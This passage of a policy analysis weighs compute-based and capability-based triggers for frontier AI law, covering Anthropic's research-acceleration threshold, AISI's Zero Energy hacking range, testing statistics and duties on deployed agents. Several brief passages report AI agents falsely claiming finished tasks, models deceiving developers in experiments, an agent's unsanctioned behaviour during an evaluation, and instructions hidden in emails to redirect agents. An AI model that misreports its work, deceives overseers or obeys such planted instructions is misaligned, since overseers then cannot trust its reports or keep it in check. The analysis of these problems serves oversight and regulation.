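In the United States, Maldonado would give a similar job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have to consult industry on its capability-based definition. Sexton would let federal officials designate models by capability in coordination with the Center, because only the federal government can set a single national standard.

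Both proposals leave important choices open. Maldonado wants the definition to cover a relatively small number of models and also to follow the abilities that create catastrophic risk. Those aims are compatible only while few companies can build dangerous models. Once the abilities spread, the Center would have to choose between a short list and a complete one. It would also need access to the models, but Sexton describes its work with developers as voluntary, and a definition based on test results is of little use when a company declines to be tested. The European delay suggests that Congress should grant the power to revise the definition and also set a deadline for each revision.

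### Compute first, then test results

A law can use compute and capability in sequence. Developers who train a model with more than a set amount of compute would have to test it, and their other duties would depend on the results. If the model showed no dangerous ability, the developer might only have to publish the results. If it gave serious help with a pathogen, the developer might also have to protect the weights against theft, add safeguards before release and pay for an outside audit.

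This removes much of the unfairness of a pure compute rule, since a large but harmless model only has to be tested. Dangerous models below the compute line would still not have to be tested. Vanschoren's version partly fixes this by replacing compute in the first stage with a cheap test of general ability for all general-purpose models. Those that did well would go on to targeted tests for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, and so would any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, whatever its general ability.

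Testing every model again raises the worry that small developers would pay for tests of harmless models, but general benchmarks cost little to run. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a test as too expensive if it costs over $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. They also propose that a model scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro should need no further tests.

Designs also differ in whether low scores on capability tests can release a developer from duties. The EU Act allows this by letting a developer rebut the compute presumption with evidence of limited capability. Toh and Jain assign each system to the highest tier that any of their measures indicates, so low test scores can't move a system below the tier its compute indicates. Their approach gives developers less to gain from low scores, but it keeps harmless models that were trained inefficiently under rules they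 don't need.

### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds. Each has a safety framework that calls for stronger security and tighter release controls when a model has certain dangerous abilities. California's SB 53 builds on this practice. It is in effect a two-stage design in which the law determines which large developers are covered, and those developers then set their own capability thresholds.

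A decision Anthropic made in November 2026 is a good test of how such thresholds work. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways the company can meet the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI that speeds up AI research. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the earlier rate. AI, as opposed to more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. The company can meet this second condition before the doubling happens, because it only has to "observe or expect" it.

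On 9 November, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In the card, the company said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models.

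The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. But a statute triggered by a released model's demonstrated ability would have required nothing of Anthropic that week, while one that copied the company's policy would have applied immediately. Its duties would have had to cover the research operation itself, because there was no particular model to attach them to.

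Anthropic had a practical reason to include expectations. Benchmark results show faster progress only after the research behind it is done, and the company had admitted on 2 November that it recognised an earlier acceleration only after it had happened. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit evaluator that read the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had reached a factor of two by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not. Nobody can measure the pace of research finely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so a rule that required proof of a doubling would have taken effect on a more or less arbitrary date.

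Expectations are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publicly discussing forecasts for future models, among other material, and the company doesn't specify in the prospectus which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. A regulator could demand the forecasts, which is an argument for putting such a threshold into law.

Legislation would also determine what a developer must do after meeting the threshold. Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for insider threats (from people and AI systems), and report on its progress. Its policy also recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, but the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom that the company had met the threshold. A statute could require prompt notice and impose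 the same duties on Anthropic's competitors.

### The incentive not to look

Anthropic reported a result that was inconvenient for it, but a law can't count on every company to do the same. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a capability trigger would give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. They consider this especially harmful because the public depends on large developers for much of what it knows about the risks.

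If only a positive test result triggers a rule's duties, a developer lowers its expected compliance costs by not testing. Suppose a test costs *T*, the duties cost *D*, and the developer puts the probability of a positive result at *p*. Testing then costs the developer *T* + *pD* on average, while not testing costs nothing.

The calculation changes if the law treats an untested model as dangerous. The developer pays *D* without a test and expects to pay *T* + *pD* with one, so testing is cheaper whenever *T* is less than (1 − *p*)*D*. With a test costing $1 million, duties costing $20 million and even odds that the model is dangerous, the developer expects to pay $11 million if it tests and $20 million if it doesn't. The EU presumption works roughly like this for models above 10^25 operations. The incentive fails when the developer is almost sure that its model is dangerous, because it can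 save the price of the test by accepting the duties. The law then covers the model without anyone learning what it can do.

The more reliable answer is to require developers to test their models, whatever the results. Who must test depends on compute, company size or spending, and a developer that skips the tests breaks the law even if its model turns out to be harmless. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour something similar, triggered, for example, by spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Companies above that threshold might have to disclose at regular intervals what tests they had run and whether they had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model they were training, storing or deploying. They might also have to disclose major decisions made between those dates.

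They object only to making the whole regime depend on a finding that a model is dangerous. In a note, they accept that it might be reasonable to impose certain requirements on a developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, if legislators draft the trigger cautiously. This position is compatible with a two-stage law whose first stage depends on spending. Such a law would also cover Anthropic no matter how little compute each of its models used, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

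A developer required to test its model could still test it badly, by giving it poor tools or too little time, or by training it to do worse on the questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to help, since customers would see a low score as a sign of a weak product. That is plausible for mathematics and programming, but a low score on a weapons test is good publicity, so reputation would encourage bad testing there. They also propose banning developers from training on the test questions, and using the regulator's result if the regulator gets much better performance from the model with the same methods.

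Stopping the tests early, as the study proposes, can easily weaken a rule. The hypothetical model above scored 70% on MMLU-Pro and 1.60 on the index. If its developer pushed the MMLU-Pro result down to 64%, the index would still be 1.44, well above the threshold of 0.99, but the model would drop out at the first test. The study's percentages are only illustrative. A regulator could also run the full set of tests on a random sample of the models that drop out early.

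If the regulator could inspect developers, staying silent or testing weakly would be riskier for them. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). The European Commission's *Call for participants* also asks experts for advice on "embedded evaluations". Martino Lena thinks access is necessary but not enough, because developers still decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She proposes that the AI Office use a public taxonomy to make those decisions visible without dictating them. This would at least let a regulator distinguish a developer that found nothing from one that stopped early.

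### Acting before the ability exists

Ball and Ramakrishnan's other main objection is that such a rule could take effect too late. A dangerous ability or tendency is likely to arise during training, when it is hardest to detect, and it may not be possible to confirm it until training ends. By the time a test triggers the law, a spy may have stolen the weights or the developer may have started using the model internally. They also want regulation to help society understand the risks before clearly dangerous models exist, which a rule that applies only once there is a dangerous model can't do.

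Legislators can make the trigger apply earlier by basing it on forecasts, as Anthropic's policy does with "expect" and the EU Act does with its early notice. This works better for compute than for capability, because a company can calculate the operations in a planned run, but predicting capabilities from scaling laws is "still elusive", according to Hobbhahn and colleagues. Testing partly trained versions at set points would give earlier evidence, though an ability might appear between two tests. Security during training therefore has to be a first-stage duty that applies to every developer above the compute or spending line, before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

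It is also unclear which abilities and tendencies are dangerous enough to name in a rule. In experiments, for example, models have deceived their developers, but researchers disagree about how well this predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. In 2025 Vanschoren described cybersecurity testing as quite mature, but tests for manipulation and loss of control as at an early stage. A legislature could therefore begin with an absolute threshold for cyberattacks and rely on disclosure for the other risks until the tests improve.

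Even good tests can miss a danger if they examine one model at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One is a powerful autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and the other is much weaker but was trained on unpublished data about biological threats. Each might stay below a capability threshold when tested separately, yet the agent could use the weaker model to do something neither could do alone. To catch this, the rule would have to require developers to test the combinations of models and tools they run.

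## What does it take to measure capability for legal purposes?

A capability trigger needs a measurement that would hold up if a developer challenged it. Evaluators have to decide what harm to look for, build tasks that resemble it, get the best performance they can from the model, score its attempts, and judge whether the result meets the threshold. A test of hacking ability that the UK's AISI published on 1 December 2026 shows how much work this takes and how many choices affect the result.

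### From threat scenario to task

Evaluators begin with threat modelling, in which they and outside experts work out how an attacker could cause serious harm and what currently stops most people who might try. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's account of its members' practices, describes three kinds of assessment that can follow. The one that takes the fewest resources compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe enough to release. A bottleneck assessment tests a skill that experts think attackers lack, such as the laboratory technique needed to make a biological weapon. A threat simulation runs through a large part of the attack. For a biological weapon, novices might attempt simulated laboratory work, some with the model's help and some without, so that evaluators can compare how many succeed.

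Trials with people are slow and need many participants. Suppose 20% of novices succeed without the model and 40% succeed with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, an evaluator needs about 80 people in each group. If the model raises the success rate only to 30%, the evaluator needs about 290 in each.

Hacking is easier to test because the target can be a simulated network. AISI first relied on "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a file to find a hidden string. It has tested models on 95 of them since 2023, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). But these puzzles are simpler than real attacks and rarely include defenders who monitor the network, as Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at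 UK AISI*. So AISI began building cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish.

The newest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no planted weakness for the model to find. The model starts on a computer with access to the network but no login for it, and has to recover the scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research division. AISI gave the models only this goal, with no further guidance.

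AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

At those prices, the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $2,000. That is twice the limit that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested for a general benchmark, but trivial for a company that trains frontier models. The expensive part was the five months of specialist work. AISI may soon have to repeat that work, because it can't use a range that two models solve every time to tell which of them is better, or how much better the next one is. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected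 the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Public tests can go out of date even faster. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The older flaws may have been easier, or the model may have learned about them in training. Either way, if a statute named the original test, a regulator would now learn very little from the results. It would be better for the statute to describe the ability and let a regulator replace the test tasks.

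### How test conditions change the result

The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators use prompts, tools, scaffolding and sometimes further training to find the most a model can do. A low score may mean only that the model refused to answer, had poor tools or ran out of time. Models may also behave differently when being tested.

The limit on an agent's computation, which AI companies count in tokens, can matter as much as the choice of model. For its narrower hacking tasks, AISI estimated the longest task a model could complete with at least an 80% chance of success, measuring length by the time a skilled person would take. The best models managed tasks of about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. A law with an 8-hour threshold would therefore cover the same model if it were tested at the higher limit, but not at the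 lower one.

A low token limit affects long tasks first. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and can use billions on a week's work. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra computation, so a test with a low limit understates how fast abilities are improving. The effect of the limit is large in programming and hacking, where an agent can check its own work, but on a set of health questions every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

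AISI recommends reporting a curve that shows how performance rises with the amount of computation used in the test. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. Where a low score releases a developer from legal duties, as in the EU's rebuttal procedure, the developer should have to show that more computation would no longer raise the score. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would set how much computation is enough to test a given model.

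Safeguards also affect what a model can do in practice. AISI notes in the summary of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its results don't reflect the OpenAI models' performance in public use, because it tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker could still get through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the odds of at least one success in eight attempts would be better than even. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors risky accounts, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

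A trigger based on the model's own capability should use test results with safeguards off, because anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. Tests with safeguards on measure the product that customers use. A regulator needs both kinds of results, but only the developer can supply a version without safeguards. An outside evaluator with only an ordinary customer account may therefore be unable to tell whether a model lacks a capability or its safeguards are blocking it.

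A setup error also affected AISI's result. Zero Energy's router was misconfigured, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI disclosed the error, and the models still had to do difficult and original work. But if a legal duty had depended on the result, OpenAI could reasonably have asked for another test on a corrected range. AISI had only four days in mid-November to test GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI released the model within days of the tests. A law that relies on such tests before release would need to allow time to correct errors and hear appeals.

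### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

A score alone does not show that a model has met a threshold. Under its safety framework, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given "only a high level desired goal".

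Zero Energy resembles the second condition, and AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. It is less clear how closely the range resembles a hardened target. Its machines had automated protection, but there were no human or AI security staff to respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that worked poorly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small and had no cloud services, a setup few companies have today. Those features favoured the attacker or made the test less typical. However, the range also had no real users to trick and no neglected old machines, either of which can give an attacker an easier way in. AISI also thinks better scaffolding, more computation or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

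Experts could weigh those points differently, so the law has to specify how sure they must be. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for the model. A rule with that standard would apply much earlier than one requiring proof that the model had reached the level. The lower standard suits inexpensive duties such as reporting and better security. Stopping a release would probably require stronger evidence, because a mistake would cost the developer far more.

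### Best performance or usual performance

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's best performance can differ from its reliable performance, even on easy questions. They tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants, and each family was built around a question that at least one leading model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They passed every family when one success out of four was enough, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and the strict measure ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

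The gap can be even wider on hard tasks. If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and its chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With *p* = 0.3, a model would succeed at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time, but would succeed in all ten only about 6 times in a million.

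For deliberate misuse, a law should usually be based on a model's best performance, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. At $168 an attempt, a budget of $10,000 pays for 59 attempts. Over those attempts, a model that succeeded only 5% of the time would have about a 95% chance of at least one success, yet it would fall well below a threshold of 50% success on a single try.

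But this assumes that failed attempts do the attacker little harm. That is less likely when defenders are watching, because a clumsy first attempt may alert them. In biology, a novice might follow a wrong instruction for weeks before noticing. The usual success rate matters more for those risks, and it matters most for accidents, where nobody is choosing the best of many answers.

A threshold for hacking could therefore specify a budget as well as a task. The law might cover any model that gives an attacker with $10,000 and no special skill a good chance of at least one success. More models would meet such a threshold as prices fell. Earlier in 2026, Bowley estimated in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* that one complete success on The Last Ones would cost about $2,900 to $3,500 in computation, more than the $1,750 to $2,625 a human expert would charge. By December, the median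 run on a much harder range cost $168.

### Errors near the line

Even if everyone agrees on the test conditions, a test with a limited number of tasks only estimates a model's true success rate. Suppose a law covers any model that succeeds on at least 50% of a set of tasks, and a model's true rate is 45%. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the measured rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true rate and *n* is the number of tasks. With 50 tasks, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and the model has about a 28% chance of reaching 50% and being wrongly covered. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 2.5 points and that chance falls to about 2.5%.

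The opposite mistake, failing to cover a model that is over the line, is nearly as common. The law would miss a model with a true rate of 55% about 20% of the time if the test had 50 tasks, and 2% of the time if it had 400. Even 400 tasks are too few for a model very close to the line. If the true rate is 49%, the law still wrongly covers the model 36% of the time, and reducing that to 2.5% would take about 9,600 tasks.

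These figures assume that results on different tasks are independent. But many test sets contain groups of similar tasks, and a model that solves one task in a group will often solve the others. If the 400 tasks came in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group, they would provide only as much information as about 160 independent tasks. The chance of wrongly covering the model with the 45% rate would rise from 2.5% to about 11%.

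Published results have the same problem. The 95% ranges in the table below come from the standard exact method for a success rate, which treats each attempt as independent. The FrontierCyber results come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation that the security company Irregular carried out with OpenAI.

| Model and test | Successes | Measured rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
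| Mythos Preview, later version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 | 15% | 11–20% |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierCyber | 86 of 226 | 38% | 32–45% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 100% | 74–100% |

A law with a 50% threshold would have covered the later version of Mythos Preview but not the earlier one. Yet if the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between their scores about 37% of the time. FrontierCyber's 226 challenges give much clearer results, which show that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol and that Astra's success rate on that test is below 50%. But they don't establish whether that rate is above or below a threshold of 40%.

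Larger test sets can still fail to distinguish between models. On AISI's hardest capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference the institute considered within the margin of error. A 70% threshold would nonetheless have covered only GPT-5.5.

The 12 successes on Zero Energy show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into that network. Repeating the test doesn't show how the model would do on other networks, and AISI can't build hundreds of ranges when each takes five months. So the most realistic tests are also the hardest to vary. Short puzzles allow more precise measurement, but the skills they measure are less closely tied to the danger. Long tasks also cost more to run. At Zero Energy's price of about $2.30 per million tokens, a task that used a billion tokens would cost $2,300 per attempt, and one attempt at each of 400 such tasks would cost over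 $900,000.

Legislators can decide in advance whether they would rather risk covering too many models or too few. A cautious law could cover every model unless the test showed, with 95% confidence, that its true success rate was below 50%. On a 50-task test, this law would cover a model that solved 19 or more (38%). A law that required the regulator to prove that the rate was above 50% would cover only a model that solved at least 32 (64%). With 400 tasks, the two cut-offs would be 46% and 54%. Longer tests therefore help both sides, and a developer whose model scores between the cut-offs should be free to pay for more tasks. Both sides should agree on the number of tasks before the test begins, so that the developer can't keep adding tasks and stop as soon as the score looks good.

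### Certifying a failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a more formal version of this division between the legal choice and the measurement. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which the system will operate. A statistical test then calculates an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, without access to its inner workings. The proposal borrows from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours.

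The test takes an input, such as a camera image for an automatic brake, and makes many small random changes to it. For each changed version, it records the system's confidence in the most plausible wrong answer. If those values follow a normal distribution, or can be converted to one, their distribution gives the probability that a random change will cause an error. The test then averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where an exact calculation is possible, its estimates were within 1% of the true values and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours.

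Fitting a curve makes the method practical, because testers who only counted failures would need about 3 billion trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below one in a billion. But the estimated rate of a very rare failure depends on the far end of the fitted curve, where there may be no data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the values do not always follow the distribution the method needs.

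For dangerous capabilities, the larger problem is that the method covers random errors and explicitly excludes deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the wording of harmful requests made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time, and an attacker would look for those changes instead of choosing requests at random. A certificate of this kind could suit a braking system or a medical tool. For a weapons threshold, the part worth copying is the first stage, in which a public authority has to set a numerical limit on the risk it will accept.

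### Too few independent evaluators

A law that depended on such tests would need many more people able to run them. AISI has a team for cyber and autonomous systems, government backing and help from national security experts. Even so, its published Zero Energy results cover only three models, all from one company, and it expects to test other laboratories' models later. Epoch AI expected about 30 models to exceed the American compute threshold by 2027. Not all of them would need a test as demanding as Zero Energy, but a capability trigger would also have to cover dangerous models below that threshold.

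Evaluation is also getting harder. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, good evaluations are becoming longer and more expensive, while faster releases leave less time to run them. Evaluators also have to keep the models under control during the tests. AISI has published a report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a routine cyber evaluation, and in October 2026 it described how it had changed its testing security. An evaluator without secure computers of its own would be a poor choice for testing a model that can break into hardened networks.

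Better statistics can save some of this effort. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a method that keeps testing only where a model's results are still uncertain. In an evaluation with 200 questions and ten planned attempts at each, it cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97%. This reduces computation and waiting, but it helps less with the shortage of people who can design a realistic attack or judge whether a novice's laboratory work would have succeeded.

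Evaluators can also save the expensive tests for the models that need them. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence in which a developer first compares a new model with an older one already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer tests for the missing skills and simulates the whole attack only if the model appears to have them. A law could follow the same order, with independent evaluators concentrating on the last stage.

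### Compared with counting compute

A developer can calculate training compute from records it already has, without building a simulated company or recruiting novices. The result doesn't depend on how hard testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. A 5% error in the count matters only for a model within 5% of the threshold, and few models will be that close when the largest training runs grow several-fold each year.

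Capability tests may be worth the extra cost because compute is such a rough guide to danger, but regulators would have to keep paying to repeat them. Unlike a compute count, a capability result can go out of date without further training, because cheaper computation and better scaffolding let people do more with the same model.

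## What would safety duties on a deployed system require?

Duties on a deployed system would apply to the whole product, not only the model inside it. The supplier would have to show that the product is safe in the form people use, and show this again when the product changes. No current law requires all of this for catastrophic risks, but American and EU rules already contain many of the elements.

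### What a test of the model leaves out

What an AI can do depends partly on what people connect it to. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compare a very large model that only writes text with a smaller, older one that works in a loop and can change a live database. They call the smaller model "highly agentic" and say the large one has no agency. Yet the G7's guidance on "advanced AI" concentrates on the most advanced models. Their argument works well for accidents and sabotage, because even a mediocre model can wipe a database if it has write access. It matters less for weapons, because permissions alone won't enable a weak model to design a pathogen.

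The number of model copies a system runs also matters. Developers increasingly split a hard task into parts and give each part to a separate agent. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a system of "dozens or hundreds of mini models running in parallel" is really less dangerous than one full-size model just because each small model took less compute to train. If a developer trains a small model with 10^25 operations and runs 300 copies of it, the total under California's law is still 10^25, because copying the weights involves no training. A capability test would detect the difference between one copy and 300 only if evaluators ran the copies together.

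Even the complete system can behave differently in a new place. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business. In Anthropic's offices, an improved version with a second agent acting as chief executive did much better than the original. But at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same improved system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

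Ball and Ramakrishnan write that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se", and that safety is often a property of the systems and processes around a model. They conclude that the law should regulate large AI companies, partly because rules on use, such as those in Texas's HB 1709, could burden ordinary businesses. But their point about safety also supports duties on the deployed system.

### Testing the assembled system

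Deployment-stage evaluation tests a system in the form people will use or already use. For a coding assistant, testers would keep its safeguards on and include the most permissive mode a customer can choose, the largest computing budget and the most agents that can work at once.

Testers can't try every path an agent might take. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that an agent with *k* tools can take up to *k*^*n* paths over *n* steps. With 20 tools and five steps, that is up to 3.2 million paths. Testers therefore have to choose the most dangerous settings and sample the rest. To prove compliance, the company would need a record of the exact configuration, the logs of each run, and enough access for an outside assessor to repeat the tests.

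Regulators would also have to decide what standard a system must meet. The EU AI Act requires "accuracy", which works for a system that reads X-rays. But Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where no single decision is clearly correct. It would be easier to test whether such an agent avoids a list of prohibited outcomes, such as releasing applicants' private records.

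For catastrophic risks, the closest existing rule is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It is voluntary, but a developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the AI Act. To follow it, developers of the most capable models must test for four dangers: offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The tests must cover the model's use within systems with tools and scaffolding. However, this duty falls on the model's developer, which can't foresee every system other companies will build.

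The Act's rules for high-risk systems do apply to the finished product. A system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs outside certification, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its intended use is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and policing. The supplier must manage the system's risks throughout its life, keep logs, make human oversight possible and protect the system against attack. It must also assess the system against these requirements before selling it. Most companies with systems on the list can do this themselves.

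These rules depend on how a system is used, so the same software can face very different duties. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent that screens CVs must meet all the high-risk requirements, while one that summarises meetings must meet only transparency rules. A coding agent with terminal access isn't on the high-risk list, although it is much more relevant than a recruitment tool to the cyberattacks that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

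Draft guidelines from May 2026 could widen the high-risk category. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its supplier consistently ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. But the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

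### A published deployment report

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The draft Great American AI Act would require a report before or at the release of a new model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the federal report would cover the release date, languages, types of output, intended use, restrictions, risk assessments and steps taken to reduce risk.

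A reader could learn a lot about the model from such a report without learning what an agent built on it is allowed to do. A system report would add the agent's tools, default and maximum permissions, limits on computation and on the number of agents, and safeguards. It would also identify which configurations the company had tested. An auditor could then compare the report with the product's actual settings. Some details would help attackers, so the public might get a shorter version than the regulator. The federal draft already allows redactions for cybersecurity and trade secrets.

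Companies publish little of this voluntarily. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products cited by Nannini and colleagues, found that fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported outside safety evaluations.

In July 2026, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its duties grow with the size of the developer and include model cards, audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Under the bill's text, licensed outside organisations would assess how "very large" developers monitor risks and deal with those they detect (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*). An assessor could ask how a company controls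 its agents, but would be assessing the company's practices rather than any one product.

The larger draft would also give the distinction between models and systems a new legal effect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, for three years it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not state laws on the use or deployment of AI. A state could probably still require a company to log what its agents do, but courts might have to decide whether a duty to test an agent before release regulates development or deployment.

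### Limits on tools and permissions

An agent that summarises a user's email needs to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything. Nannini and colleagues argue that the company should enforce this limit outside the model, by giving the agent a read-only connection. Telling the model not to delete files is not a security control, because the model may not follow the instruction, or an attacker may hide contrary instructions in an email it reads.

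To test the limits, evaluators would plant such instructions, give the agent goals that could lead it to exceed those limits, and check whether the connected services refuse forbidden requests. To show compliance, the company could provide its permission settings for each tool, records of refused requests, and evidence that login credentials expire after a single action. The closest law is the EU's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems. The American state laws require large developers to describe how they reduce catastrophic risk, but they don't set limits on what an agent may access.

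Permissions can't stop every harmful action, because an agent can misuse access it legitimately has. An agent allowed to pay invoices can pay a fraudulent one. A person may need to approve each action that can't be undone, such as sending money or deleting the only copy of a file. Requiring approval for every action would make agents useless and teach people to click "yes" without reading. Nannini and colleagues suggest deciding case by case, so that a small routine payment goes through but a large unusual one waits for approval. The agent would meanwhile continue with work that doesn't depend on the delayed payment.

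### Monitoring and logging

After an incident, investigators need to know what the agent did, which tools it used and who authorised it. They can't rely on the agent's own account, because in one study that Nannini and colleagues describe, agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the computer showed they hadn't. Software outside the model therefore has to record this information.

An evaluator could test the log by running a known series of actions and asking someone else to reconstruct them from the log alone. An auditor could also compare samples from the log with independent records, such as a bank's list of payments. The EU Act requires logging for high-risk systems, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents but doesn't specify what logs they must keep to detect them.

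Deciding how long to keep the logs is difficult. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets some customers opt out of retention, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026). If an investigation began six weeks after an incident, the logs might already be gone. But keeping logs longer means storing more private conversations, and Ansari considers monitoring individual queries legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. A law could reduce this conflict by requiring companies to keep records of an agent's actions for longer than the text of its conversations.

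### Which controls already exist

Many of these duties belong to what Ansari calls inference-time governance, which means controls that apply when someone runs a trained model rather than when a developer trains it. The September 2026 study lists 20 such controls and assesses which are feasible, using product documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

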